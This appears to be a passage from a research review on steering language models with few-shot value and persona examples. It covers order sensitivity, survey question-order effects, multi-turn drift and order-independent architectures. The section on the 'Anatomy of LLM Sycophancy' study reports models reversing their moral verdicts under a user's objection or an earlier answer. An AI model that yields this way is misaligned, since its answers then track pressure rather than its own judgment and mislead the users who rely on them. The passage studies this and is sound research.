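One-sided examples lowered GPT-4.1's score by about 1 to 1.5 points but didn't pull it towards the label they showed. After five examples of unacceptable acts, the model caught 98.2% of the unacceptable acts in the test, compared with 98.1% after balanced examples. After five examples of acceptable acts, a slightly smaller share of its "unacceptable" verdicts was right, whereas copying the "acceptable" label would be expected to raise that share. The early GPT-3 models, by contrast, tended to repeat whichever label was most common in the prompt.

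The ETHICS result is encouraging, but it is a weak test of steering. GPT-4.1 already agreed with the labels on 94.6% of the questions without examples, and balanced examples that showed only answers added just 0.6 points. Changing the composition of examples that have so little effect can't do much harm. Steering toward a persona such as narcissism requires the model to give answers it normally wouldn't, which the ETHICS test did not.

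The choice of models made the test even easier. For each dataset, Thomas and colleagues ran these variations on the model that had performed best. On a set of Reddit dilemmas with five possible verdicts, examples affected Gemini 2.5 Pro far more than Claude Sonnet 4, the top scorer. Gemini's accuracy rose from 34.8% without examples to 47.3% with them, and to 60.0% when the examples included reasoning. But the researchers tested a narrower set of examples only on Claude, whose accuracy fell from 65.6% to 62.9% when the examples left out three of the five verdicts.

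Changing the instructions had a larger effect on the same dilemmas. When a prompt without examples asked Claude to reason from a named value, changing that value from conformity to self-direction lowered Claude's accuracy by 6.6 points.

Each figure comes from a single run, and on ETHICS a 1-point difference is 9 to 17 questions, depending on how many questions the prompt covered. The results from Llama-2 and GPT-4.1 could both be right, since examples should matter most when they have to overcome a model's default answers. It is unclear how much mixed or one-sided examples affect a current model being steered away from those defaults.

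### A shuffle test that averages over orders

The most direct evidence about the order of value examples is a short robustness check by Choenni and Shutova. They gave Llama-3-8B 237 statements from the World Values Survey with a gap to fill, and aimed for the majority answer in the United States. On 117 statements, the model missed that answer at least once in ten tries. For each of these, they added to the prompt five examples whose wording overlapped most with the test statement. The share of matching answers rose on 73% of the 117 statements, stayed the same on 9% and fell on 18%. Randomly chosen examples did less well.

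Choenni and Shutova then shuffled the examples, and the share again rose on 73% of the statements. They take this as a sign that the method is "not very sensitive" to order.

The test can't measure how much the results differ from one order to another, because the researchers reshuffled the examples before each of the ten responses to a question. Each question's score is therefore an average over orders.

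| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Under 60 of the orders | Always the intended answer | The intended answer half the time |
| Under the other 60 orders | Never the intended answer | The intended answer half the time |
| Expected score when reshuffling every time | 50% | 50% |
| Expected score when keeping one order | 100% or 0% | 50% |

Order decides everything on question A and nothing on question B. Yet each reshuffled response has the same one-in-two chance of being the intended answer on both questions, so even the scatter of the ten responses looks the same. Let pⱼ be the probability of the intended answer under order j, and p̄ the average of these probabilities. The variance of a single reshuffled response has two parts:

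p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) + variance of pⱼ across orders

The first part is randomness within an order, and the second is order sensitivity. They are 0 and 0.25 for question A, and 0.25 and 0 for question B. Reshuffling the examples every time measures only the total, which is 0.25 for both questions.

The test would also record the same success on both questions. If the model gave the intended answer in two of ten tries without examples, ten tries with the examples reshuffled each time would produce more than two intended answers about 95% of the time. But someone who kept one order for question A would have a 50% chance of never getting the intended answer.

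The matching totals are evidence only against a large shift in one direction. Question A would improve 50% of the time with one fixed order and 95% of the time with reshuffling. If many of the 117 statements were like this, reshuffling should have pushed the total well above 73%. But the effect reverses when the model starts from a higher score. If it gave the intended answer six times out of ten without examples, reshuffling would lower the chance of an improvement from 50% to 17%.

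The 73% figure is also less reliable than it looks, because any rise counts as an improvement, even from nine matching answers to ten. Suppose a model gives the majority answer 95% of the time, whether or not it sees examples. It has a 40% chance of giving another answer at least once in ten tries, which would put the question in the test. If those ten tries are also the baseline, a second set of ten will score higher about two times in three.

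Chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect, though. Another model, Command R, usually started with few or no matching answers on the statements it got wrong. It improved on 65% of them, most often reaching ten matching answers out of ten. The examples clearly steered the models, but the exact share of improved questions is uncertain.

### Pattern or copying

The paper prints three corrected answers with their examples, so readers can check whether Llama-3 simply copied a label. In one case, the five examples expressed a favourable view of immigration. Three said "agree" and two said "disagree", with "agree" last. The model disagreed that immigration increases the risk of terrorism, which fits the view in the examples, although recency bias and majority-label bias would both have favoured "agree".

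A second case also goes against both biases. Three example answers agreed that God, heaven and hell exist, and two disagreed that men make better leaders than women. The last example answer was again "agree", but the model answered "disagree" to the statement that women are less corrupt than men. Its stated reason was that the earlier answers rejected generalisations about gender.

In the remaining case, the examples expressed no confidence in the press, the banks or parliament, and complete confidence in the courts and the police. The model's answer expressed no confidence in the government. Copying either the most common label or the last one would have produced the same answer, since both were "no".

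Choenni and Shutova found a few other cases in which the model's explanation described a superficial rule, such as agreeing because the earlier examples showed agreement. The model gave its explanations after answering, so they may not reflect what caused its answers. Three printed successes are also too few to show how often a model follows the content of its examples.

### How rarely researchers rearrange the examples

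Dai and Patel (2026) report in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* that when a prompt mixed harmless and harmful examples, the later ones had more influence.

Choenni and Shutova's check appears to be the only published test that reshuffles examples of survey values. No published study seems to report a flip rate between fixed orders of value or persona examples, although researchers have varied nearly everything else in such prompts.

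Experiments commonly change the examples and their order together. For example, *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (2024) draws persona statements at random, puts them in the system prompt as principles and varies their number. Li and colleagues used a default order to separate the effect of the examples from the effect of their order, and this would also work for personas.

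Other studies steer a model towards a group by showing how its members answered related survey questions. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) adds the group's real distributions of opinion to a description of the group, partly because descriptions alone can lead to stereotypes. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) uses up to five such questions. Another of its conditions steers with only the group's name, but the prompt still includes five examples from a random group to show the format. When the model has to estimate the group's distribution, the prompt includes an instruction not to follow the distributions in those examples. This precaution makes sense because examples meant only to show the format may also steer the model.

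Studies of personas that vary order tend to rearrange something other than examples. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) permutes the answer options shown to a model with a persona, and *CAPE* (2025) permutes the questions in a personality test. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) keeps everything in one order. It describes each simulated survey respondent with 31 attributes, starting with country and ending with 21 personal values just before the question. The paper acknowledges that this layout may have influenced its results. If the model had a recency bias, for example, it would give the values more weight than the country. A fixed order treats all respondents alike, but it hides any effect the order has on all of them.

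The amount of computing required can't explain why so few people have run the test. In Choi and Li's experiments, 300 test statements took about 30 seconds for each persona, so testing one fixed set in all six orders for all 99 personas would take about five hours on one graphics processor. For Choenni and Shutova's 117 statements, ten fixed orders with ten responses each would require 11,700 short answers from a small model. The belief dynamics experiments already used 100 random sequences of persona examples for each prompt length, but the equation was fitted to the averages.

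The theory predicts that a prompt made only of agreeing statements with similar likelihood ratios will be less sensitive to order than a mixed one, because swapping two equally strong examples has no effect in the simple model with position weights. Such a test could check this prediction. If it holds, the change that helped Llama-2 most in the selection experiments would also protect against an unlucky order.

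### Side effects on other values

Even when the target value changes as intended, other values may change too. Chen and Shen measured this with 264 everyday scenes set in 12 countries, such as a family breakfast or a free health fair. For each scene, a model wrote actions that expressed or suppressed each of 56 specific values, for a total of 29,568 actions. The 56 values belong to Schwartz's ten broader ones.

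Chen and Shen tested four models, which rated the actions on a five-point scale before and after steering. They converted each rating to a number from −1 to 1, reversed the sign if the action went against the value, and averaged the results for each of the ten values. The gain is the change in the target value's score. The table shows some of the gains with different numbers of examples.

| Model and target | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
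|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, less hedonism | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-4B, less stimulation | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, more security | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o-mini, less stimulation | −0.11 | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| GPT-4o-mini, more universalism | −0.09 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

The paper counts a positive gain as a success even when the aim is to suppress a value, so it presumably reverses the sign in those cases, although its formula doesn't show this. If so, steering meant to make GPT-4o-mini value stimulation less had the opposite effect.

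Adding examples did not reliably strengthen the steering. In 13 of the 16 combinations of model and target in the main results, the gain fell at least once as the number of examples rose from two to four to eight. For GPT-4o-mini and universalism, even the direction of the effect changed. The longer prompts contained additional examples in a new sequence, so the number, selection and order of examples could all have contributed.

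To measure side effects, Chen and Shen looked at whether values moved together. They calculated how much each value shifted on each test item, then correlated the shifts for every pair of values. Their overall index of coupling combines these correlations:

coupling = √[ (1/10) Σ r² ]

The sum runs over all 90 ordered pairs of different values, and r is the rank correlation between the two values' shifts. (Including each value's correlation of 1 with itself would make the index at least 1, and the reported figures are far lower.) The paper calls this index the system-level "value alignment tax".

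The index was between 0.09 and 0.15 in every combination in the main results. If all the correlations were equal, the index would be three times the size of each one, so a typical correlation was only about 0.03 to 0.05. That is very weak, although some pairs may have been more strongly linked. Conformity, tradition and security were often among the most strongly coupled values. Showing how much of the coupling came from steering would require a comparison with two runs of the same unsteered model.

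A larger gain didn't necessarily bring more coupling. With eight examples against hedonism, Gemini's gain was 0.83 and GPT-4o-mini's was 0.06, but both had a coupling of 0.13. The index also treats every joint movement as undesirable, though someone who steers towards tradition may be glad to see more conformity. The average shift in each of the other values is probably more useful to someone steering a model. The paper also defines that measure, as the shift in the other value divided by the size of the gain on the target.

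Individual cases show more clearly what can go wrong. In one, set at a health fair, the model without steering offered to guide families to services and watch their children. After four examples that suppressed power, it left the families to manage on their own. The steering was supposed to reduce the wish for status and control, but it also removed ordinary helpfulness. In another case, a family was treated dismissively. The unsteered model asked for clearer guidance, while the model steered against self-respect accepted the treatment. Chen and Shen chose these cases because the changes were large, so the cases don't show how often such changes happen.

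It is also hard to tell how much the examples contributed. Before the examples, each prompt named the target value, defined it, listed related behaviour and stated that the decisions consistently reinforced or suppressed it. Two examples often worked nearly as well as eight, which might mean that the first two were enough or that the definition caused most of the effect. Testing a prompt with the definition and no examples would help distinguish these explanations.

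Values can also interfere with each other when a prompt states them instead of giving examples. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) steered ten models by stating values and how strongly to express them. When they combined several values, a strongly stated one tended to dominate.

A steerer who uses examples may not notice that they also express a second value. The wedding, funeral and farm examples in the prompt about Omar all favour tradition, but in all three the traditional choice also supports the family. A model could reasonably conclude that the steerer wants people to put family first. Its answer to Omar wouldn't show which value it had picked up, because taking over the bakery satisfies both. The two values would conflict if Omar's parents wanted to close a bakery that had been in the family for generations and he wanted to keep it open. Replacing the wedding with an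 example in which someone keeps a custom against the family's wishes would make it clearer that the target is tradition. Reordering the original three examples would leave them just as ambiguous, though it might change which value the model follows.

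## Questionnaires and conversations: how a model's earlier answers shift its later ones

When a model answers several questions in one session, the earlier questions and answers stay in its context. They look like demonstrations, except that nobody chose them to make a point. If someone asked a model about the wedding, the funeral and the farm and then about Omar's bakery, the text before the last question would be almost the same as in the few-shot prompt, with the examples in the order the questions were asked.

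Researchers who use models as stand-ins for survey respondents have studied question order for its own sake, and their work helps fill the gap left by experiments that deliberately steer models with survey answers. Rearranging the examples in a few-shot prompt leaves the answers unchanged because the steerer wrote them, but reordering a questionnaire can also change the answers because the model writes them as it goes. Unless the researcher fixes the earlier answers, the effect of question order therefore mixes order sensitivity with selection sensitivity.

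### One earlier answer

*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) holds the model's earlier answers fixed. It tests 22 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, of which 19 are instruction-tuned and three are base models. It asks six yes/no questions about each of 120 entities, which are activities, foods, animals, and social groups such as lawyers and nurses. For chess, the questions include whether it is a sport, whether it is a game and whether it is physically demanding. Any question can come before any of the other five, which gives 30 ordered pairs per entity and 3,600 in total.

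In the main version, a system prompt tells the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey. The conversation then contains the first question, an answer that Armstrong inserted as if the model had given it, and the second question. Each pair has two versions that differ in a single token, the inserted "Yes" or "No". The coupling is the effect of that token on the second answer:

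coupling = (log-odds of "Yes" to question 2 after "Yes" to question 1) − (log-odds of "Yes" to question 2 after "No" to question 1)

A positive coupling means that the first answer makes the second more similar to it, and a negative one means less similar. Armstrong lists the inserted answers as a limitation, because a model might never have given them. They are an advantage for steering by example, because the person writing the examples also writes answers that the model might not have given.

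Changing the first answer shifted the probability of a second "Yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the smallest Qwen3. In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, a first "Yes" made a second "Yes" less likely in more than half of the pairs, whereas the early GPT-3 experiments would lead one to expect copying. In the three base models, a first "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely in 63%, 74% and 93% of pairs.

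Coupling is not necessarily an error. Someone who calls a tomato a fruit is less likely to call it a vegetable, and someone who thinks most lawyers are honest probably also thinks most are trustworthy. Suppose 100 people answer the two questions about lawyers as follows.

| | Trustworthy: yes | Trustworthy: no |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: yes | 40 | 10 |
| Honest: no | 20 | 30 |

The odds of "trustworthy" are 4 to 1 among people who said "honest" and 2 to 3 among the rest, a ratio of 6. In the other direction, the odds of "honest" are 2 to 1 among people who said "trustworthy" and 1 to 3 among the rest, also a ratio of 6. The coupling is therefore log 6, or about 1.8, in both directions. The two directions match in any such table, so they would also match for a model that treated its answers as exchangeable. Any difference between them would be an effect of order.

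Armstrong asked every pair of questions in both orders, so the data could show directly whether swapping the questions changes their coupling. The sign of the coupling depended mainly on how answers to the second question shifted after an earlier "Yes" or "No", while a measure of how strongly the first question affected the model's internal state predicted almost nothing. This hints that swapping would change the coupling for many pairs, since the second question seems to matter more than the first.

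### One internal direction with opposite effects

To find out how the first answer influences the second, Armstrong compared the model's internal state just after an inserted "Yes" with its state just after a "No". Averaging the difference over many questions gave a single direction for each model. Armstrong then removed this direction across a range of layers by replacing each state's component along it with a typical value from ordinary text. This left at most 17% of the coupling between the two answers in any model, even when Armstrong grouped the questions by how confident the model was. Removing a random direction left at least 75% on average in every instruction-tuned model tested.

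A chess question and a question about nurses therefore influence later answers through much the same internal signal. But removing this signal from Qwen3-4B also reversed about a third of its answers to questions asked on their own, so the signal doesn't only carry the influence of earlier answers.

The same signal can push the next answer towards "Yes" or "No". Armstrong added a fixed amount of it, in the direction of "Yes", to conversations that contained a "No". This moved the second answer towards "No" for 0 to 21% of questions in the three base models and 14 to 49% in their instruction-tuned versions. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later release built on the same base model as Qwen3-4B, it did so for 96%.

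Changing the system prompt could also reverse the effect. The table shows the percentage of pairs with a positive coupling in six instruction-tuned models. The last column shows the results when the system prompt describes a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent.

| Model | Survey respondent, yes/no | Survey respondent, true/false | Helpful assistant, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 12 | 18 | 81 |
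| Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 26 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44 | 46 | 62 |
| Mistral-7B | 48 | 33 | 46 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56 | 35 | 59 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 47 | 47 | 49 |

Only the first model shows a large reversal, and the assistant prompt barely changed the figures for Mistral and the two Gemma models. The reversal still matters for steering, because people often combine examples with a persona description in the system prompt. In the earlier log-odds sum, the strength of an example can change sign when the persona changes. Someone who has tested a set of examples under one system prompt therefore cannot safely assume that the set will work under another.

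It is uncertain how far this carries over to a real steering prompt. Each of Armstrong's conversations has only one earlier answer, so the study can't show whether the effects of several examples add up, cancel out or depend on their order. The two questions in a conversation also concern the same entity, whereas the examples in a steering prompt usually involve different people in different situations. Only some of the questions, such as whether most politicians are honest, are close to value judgements.

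### A test from opinion polling

Pollsters have long known that question order changes people's answers. In a 1997 poll, Gallup asked half of the respondents whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and then whether Al Gore was. It asked the other half about Gore first. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, uses the results to introduce a test for language models.

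| Rated honest and trustworthy | When asked about first | When asked about second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |

Both ratings depended on the order. But the share of people who gave the two men different ratings was almost the same in both orders, at 22.1% and 22.5%. The QQ equality (short for "quantum question") is the prediction that this share does not change:

q = P(answers differ, A asked first) − P(answers differ, B asked first) = 0

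Earlier research found that the equality held closely in 72 sets of human data, most of them from national surveys. It comes from a theory that borrows its mathematics from quantum physics, but Kang proves that a much simpler process can also satisfy it. Suppose people repeat their first answer with a fixed probability r, and otherwise answer the second question as if it had come first. If the chances of a "Yes" in first place are p_A and p_B, the probability that the two answers differ is

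(1 − r) × [p_A(1 − p_B) + (1 − p_A)p_B]

Swapping A and B leaves this unchanged, so q is zero. With r = 0.4 and the poll's ratings for each man when he was asked about first, this process would give Clinton 57% and Gore 61% when asked about second, very close to the real figures. A model that copied its last answer 40% of the time would pass the test despite a large order effect, because the equality only tests whether order effects balance in one particular way.

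Kang ran the test on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model that reacted strongly to Armstrong's system prompts, using 18 question pairs, ten of them from historical surveys. For each pair, Kang recorded the probabilities of the second answer after each possible first answer and weighted them by the probability of that first answer. The equality held to within 0.02 for five pairs and failed for the other 13.

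Kang warns against reading much into these counts because the model's answers were "saturated", or nearly certain. A pair counts as saturated if one answer has a probability above 99% at more than half of the points measured. Of the 18 pairs, 17 were saturated, as were seven of the eight that Kang repeated with a survey-respondent persona. A national poll samples many people who disagree with one another, while this test was more like questioning one very confident person. If the model's answer flips when the order changes, q can jump from 0 to nearly 1 or −1.

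One pair of questions passed even though reordering them changed the share of yes answers to each by 39 points. With one question first, the model answered yes to both 39% of the time and no to both 61% of the time. With the other first, it always answered no to both. Its two answers matched every time in both orders, so q was zero.

The answer labels also affected the results. On the 13 pairs that went beyond a plain yes/no format, the model had to reply "A" or "B", and Kang tested both ways of assigning the letters. Whether the model passed depended on the assignment for four of those pairs, and for another, switching the letters changed q from −0.56 to +0.92. An experimenter who tested only one assignment could mistake an effect of the letters for an effect of question order.

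Kang recommends checking for saturation before treating a model's probabilities as a distribution of opinion. The check would be just as useful in steering experiments, because a large change in log-odds can leave a near-certain answer unchanged. In Armstrong's tests of the instruction-tuned models, the model gave its answer to the second question a probability of at least 99% in about two-thirds of the pairs when that question was asked on its own.

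### A whole value questionnaire in one session

A longer questionnaire can show whether a model's answers fit together as one person's would. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) gave six models a standard questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory, with all 57 items in one prompt. Each item describes a person, such as someone who finds it important to take care of those close to them, and the respondent rates how similar they are to that person from 1 to 6. Three items measure each of 19 values, which are a finer division of Schwartz's original ten.

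In people, these values form a rough circle. People who prize independence also tend to prize novelty, which is next to it on the circle, and to care less about conformity, which is opposite. Rozen and colleagues ran the questionnaire 300 times with each kind of prompt, measured how strongly the values correlated across runs, and drew a map with strongly correlated values close together. The table shows how far each map was from the human one, as a sum of squared distances, so lower is better. These runs used moderate randomness in the models' answers.

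| Model | Questionnaire only | Name | Age, gender, job and hobby | Short persona written by the model | One named value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
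| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

When given only the questionnaire, the models inconsistently rated items that measure the same value. GPT-4 ranked obeying rules first and caring for those close to it 18th, whereas people rank them 16th and first. For the last column, the prompts told the model to answer as a person who emphasises a single value, such as protecting the natural environment. The value structure in these answers correlated with the human one at 0.87 to 0.95.

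With this prompt, the named value got the highest rating, its neighbours on the circle got fairly high ones, and ratings fell with distance. This is good evidence that models have learned which values go together, at least for values named in an instruction, and Choenni and Shutova's steering method depends on their having done so. It may also explain some of the side effects that Chen and Shen measured, since raising one value tends to raise its neighbours.

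But the result is weaker evidence of consistency within a session than it seems. The named value changed from run to run, and each change raised one part of the circle and lowered the opposite part. That alone would produce a circular pattern of correlations, even if earlier ratings had no effect on later ones. With the questionnaire alone, the runs barely differed, so there was little variation to correlate. Rozen and colleagues also gave the Llama models one item at a time and found no significant difference, which is consistent with the named value causing most of the pattern. They compared prompts, not item orders, so the study doesn't show how much a rating depends on the ratings before it.

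Asking every question separately can produce much less coherent results. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) had Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, answer 193 World Values Survey questions, each asked separately, as members of ten groups, such as Germans, women or conservatives. In the human data, answers to different questions rise and fall together across groups in a very stable pattern, and two random halves of the sample agree at 0.999. The model's pattern correlated with the human one at only 0.16.

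Asking the questions separately may not be the only reason the two studies' results differ, because they also used different models, surveys and personas. A group label such as "German" is a much vaguer guide to someone's values than an instruction that names a specific value. Williams and colleagues suggest generating whole sets of answers in sequence, each conditioned on the ones before. That might make the answers more coherent, but it would also expose them to order effects.

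### Question order and option order

*Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), a study of media use, provides the clearest measurement of how question order affects answers in a long questionnaire. For each of 1,144 invented Korean respondents, Gemini answered 36 questions in a single call. It did this three times in the standard order and once in a new random order for each respondent.

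Up to 14% of respondents changed their answer to a given question between runs in the standard order, and up to 32% did when the order was random. These maximums may come from different questions, so their difference does not measure the effect of order. But the repeated runs in the standard order provide a baseline that many studies lack, and they show that reordering changed answers more than ordinary randomness did.

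The average error against the real survey fell from 16.8 percentage points with the standard order to 14.8 with random orders, and the model overestimated and underestimated the same behaviours as before. Since each respondent had a different random order, many of the order effects would have cancelled out, as they do when experimenters reshuffle demonstrations for every test question. This is reassuring for someone estimating how many Koreans watch short videos, but the changed individual answers matter more to someone steering a model for one user.

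Option order, the order of the possible answers within one question, is a separate problem from question order, although papers often discuss the two together. For example, a question may list "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" first. A model that prefers the first option can show this effect even with no earlier question in its context. Kang reports that Rupprecht and colleagues tested 18 models on World Values Survey questions with ten kinds of change to the prompt, and found a consistent recency bias in almost all of them. Such a bias favours the last option in a list, which could hide or imitate the effect of a few value-laden examples. An experiment on example order should therefore keep the option order fixed, or test every order of the examples with the options both ways round.

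### Steering over several turns

In a conversation, a model may be asked the same question again with its earlier answer still in view. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, studied this in eleven closed frontier models, including gpt-6-astra and opus-5. They showed a model a short moral story with an answer already in place, sometimes added an objection from the user, and asked for the answer again. They ran about 760,000 replays, including controls with the objection deleted.

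Even without an objection, the earlier answer strongly influenced the later one. Suppose a model calls an action wrong in 80% of independent tries. If an inserted answer of "acceptable" had no influence, the model would switch back to "wrong" 80% of the time. In stories like this, where the inserted answer was the one the model gave less often, models switched back only 0.53 times as often as they would have without any influence, which would lower the 80% to about 42%. When the inserted answer came with a rationale, the ratio fell to between 0.37 and 0.40, which would lower the 80% to about 30%. An example with a rationale may therefore have more influence than a bare "Yes", although repeating a verdict on the same story is easier than applying a value to a new one.

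Objections had by far the most effect where the model was unsure. A mildly worded opposing opinion changed the model's answer about 40 percentage points more often near its tipping point than on stories where it always gave the same answer. This pattern is expected from the curve relating log-odds to probability, and it appeared here in much stronger models than those used in most experiments on example order.

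In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering a model towards a value lasts. They ran ten-turn conversations in which a second model played the user. Five scenarios set self-direction against security, and five set universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) against power. The assistant was Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B or Llama-3.1-70B. They steered it towards one of the two values while the user argued for either the same value or the other one.

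They used a system prompt, a system prompt with reminders whenever a judge model detected drift, activation steering, and a version of activation steering with automatically adjusted strength. To track the result, they trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates from the model's internal state how strongly a text expresses each value. Their score is the probe's estimate for one value minus its estimate for the other.

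Without steering, all three models leaned towards universalism and self-direction. When the steering and the user pushed the assistant in opposite directions, its average score over the conversation favoured the side that matched this lean in 39 of 48 combinations of model, method and value. It made little difference whether that side was the steering or the user. A strong prior against a persona similarly makes it harder to steer a model with persona examples.

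The averages also hid large changes during a conversation. In one condition, the system prompt favoured self-direction and the user favoured security. Qwen scored 2.10 in the first turn but between 0.1 and 0.4 after that. The larger Llama's score fell steadily from 1.13 to 0.40, while the smaller one's stayed between 0.55 and 0.83. Testing only the first reply would have made the prompt look most effective on Qwen, where its effect faded fastest.

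Qwen's score fell by 1.96 over the conversation with the system prompt, but it also fell by 1.18 with the same user and no steering, so some of the decline would have happened anyway. The larger Llama's decline is better evidence that the steering faded, because its score barely changed without steering.

In other conversations the effect reversed. When both the system prompt and the user favoured power, the smaller Llama moved towards power for three or four turns, then drifted back, reaching the universalism side by the seventh. Activation steering tended to hold its direction better, but it sometimes made the text much less coherent. Qwen's replies scored 25 out of 100 for coherence when activation steering and the user both pushed it towards security, compared with about 80 when only the user did.

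These scores depend on the probe, which is only moderately accurate. Given one text that expresses a value and one that doesn't, it ranks them correctly 82 to 84% of the time. Liscio and colleagues trained it on separate texts, not conversations, and didn't compare its scores with human judgements. A falling score might mean the assistant had stopped defending a value, or just that it had moved on to practical details.

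None of the four methods used demonstrations, so the study can't show whether steering by example fades in the same way. It could fade because each new turn pushes the examples further back. With a recency discount of 0.9 per turn, they would have only 35% of their original weight after ten turns. But every answer that fits the target also becomes a more recent example of it, which could keep the steering from fading.

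The same process could make an effect of example order persist through a conversation. If putting the farm example last tips the model's first reply towards nursing school, that reply stays in the context and may influence everything the model tells Omar afterwards. To find out, researchers would have to start the same conversation from several orders of the same examples and see whether the replies converge or diverge. Reordering the questions in a questionnaire can't settle this, because the content of the model's earlier answers may change along with their order.

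## Remedies in architecture and training

Developers can address order sensitivity by redesigning how a model processes its prompt so that the order of the examples can't affect the output, or by keeping the design and training the model to respond similarly to different orders. A redesign can be proven to work for every order of every prompt, whereas training can only lower the flip rate and may leave untested prompts sensitive.

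### Processing the examples in parallel

Set-Based Prompting, which McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, removes the order of the examples from both the position numbers and the attention mask without changing the model's weights. For the prompt about Omar's bakery, it would work as follows.

1. Markers show where the set of examples begins, where each example starts and where the set ends.
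2. Every example starts at the same position number.
3. While processing an example, the model can draw on the text before the set and on earlier tokens of the same example, but not on the other examples.
4. Omar's question starts after the highest position number in the set, and its tokens can draw on all the examples.

Suppose that an instruction takes up the first 20 positions and the examples are 30, 28 and 32 tokens long.

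| Text | Ordinary positions | Shared positions |
|---|---|---|
| Wedding | 21–50 | 21–50 |
| Funeral | 51–78 | 21–48 |
| Farm | 79–110 | 21–52 |
| Omar's question | from 111 | from 53 |

Swapping the wedding and farm examples changes the middle column but not the last one. Attention is a weighted sum whose weights depend only on the tokens' vectors and position numbers. When the examples share position numbers and attention between them is blocked, swapping them changes neither the vectors nor the position numbers, and a sum is the same in any order. The first layer therefore produces the same vectors, as does each later layer, so the answer stays the same.

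The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round, so adding the same numbers in a different sequence can give a slightly different total. In *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models via Shared Positions*, Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026) asked LLaVA, a model that accepts images, 75 questions with the answer options in all 24 orders. It gave the same answer under every order for 49% of the questions with ordinary processing and 93% with shared positions and blocked attention. Rounding caused the remaining changes, and more precise arithmetic raised the figure to 100%.

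Changing only the position numbers or only the mask may not be enough. In another test, Cheng and colleagues tied each option to a fixed place regardless of where it appeared in the prompt. The share of consistent answers fell from 49% to 20% when they did this for the position numbers alone and to 27% for the mask alone, but rose to 96% when they did it for both. But Chlon and colleagues removed most of the variation in a forecasting task by changing position numbers alone, so position numbers and the mask probably interact differently in different models.

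### What isolated examples lose

McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest that accuracy could fall because the model does less computation, processes each example with less information, and encounters a layout that never appeared in training.

Blocking attention between examples need not lose any evidence in principle. If the examples are independent given the persona, Bayes' rule can be applied using only the strength of the evidence from each one, and the tokens of the final question can still combine them. Bertsch and colleagues' many-shot results also suggest that most of the useful computation happens when the model processes the question. But a trained model may rely on doing some of this computation earlier. The wedding example alone could be about tradition or family, and in an ordinary prompt the model can begin to resolve that ambiguity while processing the funeral example.

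Most tests of Set-Based Prompting put answer options in parallel, not demonstrations. On common-sense questions, McIlroy-Young and colleagues checked whether a model's accuracy with the method fell between the share of questions it got right under both of two ordinary orders and the share it got right under at least one. Every model except Llama 3 8B Instruct met this standard, which is lenient because the range between those shares is wider than the gap between the two orders' scores. A stricter comparison used all 24 orders of the answer options on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. With Set-Based Prompting, the Llama 2 models did at least as well as in the middle half of the orders, but Llama 3 did only as well as in its worst order.

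In one small test with demonstrations, the model saw four financial statements labelled positive or negative and then classified a fifth. Three of the four had the same label, and the odd one out came either first or last. Putting the examples in parallel often gave better accuracy than the two ordinary orders, even when a question counted as correct if either order got it right. This is encouraging because the prompt closely resembles a short persona prompt.

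Numbering demonstrations that are processed in parallel puts order back into the text, so a steerer who labels them "Example 1" and "Example 2" loses the guarantee that their order won't matter. In a test where the answer was hidden in one of ten documents, processing the documents in a few parallel groups worked better than processing all ten in parallel. Grouping keeps the prompt closer to the kind of input the model was trained on, but order can still matter within each group.

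Training on the new layout can recover the lost accuracy. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, trained two versions of Llama-2-7B on MMLU questions with the options in parallel. Their loss requires the correct answer to beat the best wrong one by a margin m:

loss = max(0, m − (p − n))

Here p is the average log-probability per token of the correct answer, and n is the same average for the most probable wrong answer. On common-sense questions the models had not trained on, accuracy with parallel options rose. It exceeded the share of questions that the original models answered correctly under at least one of two ordinary orders. Ordinary training on the correct answers with the same layout lowered accuracy.

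Comparing the trained models with the original ones may overstate the benefit of training on the parallel layout, because training on multiple-choice questions could help in any layout. But models trained on ordinary prompts did worse with parallel options than models trained on parallel options, so the layout of the training data also mattered. Neither experiment shows whether the recovery carries over from options to demonstrations.

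### Averaging separate passes

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *Batch-ICL*, avoid a shared prompt altogether. To use four examples, they run the model four times, each time with one example followed by the question. At one chosen layer, they take the attention output at the question's last token from each run and average the four vectors:

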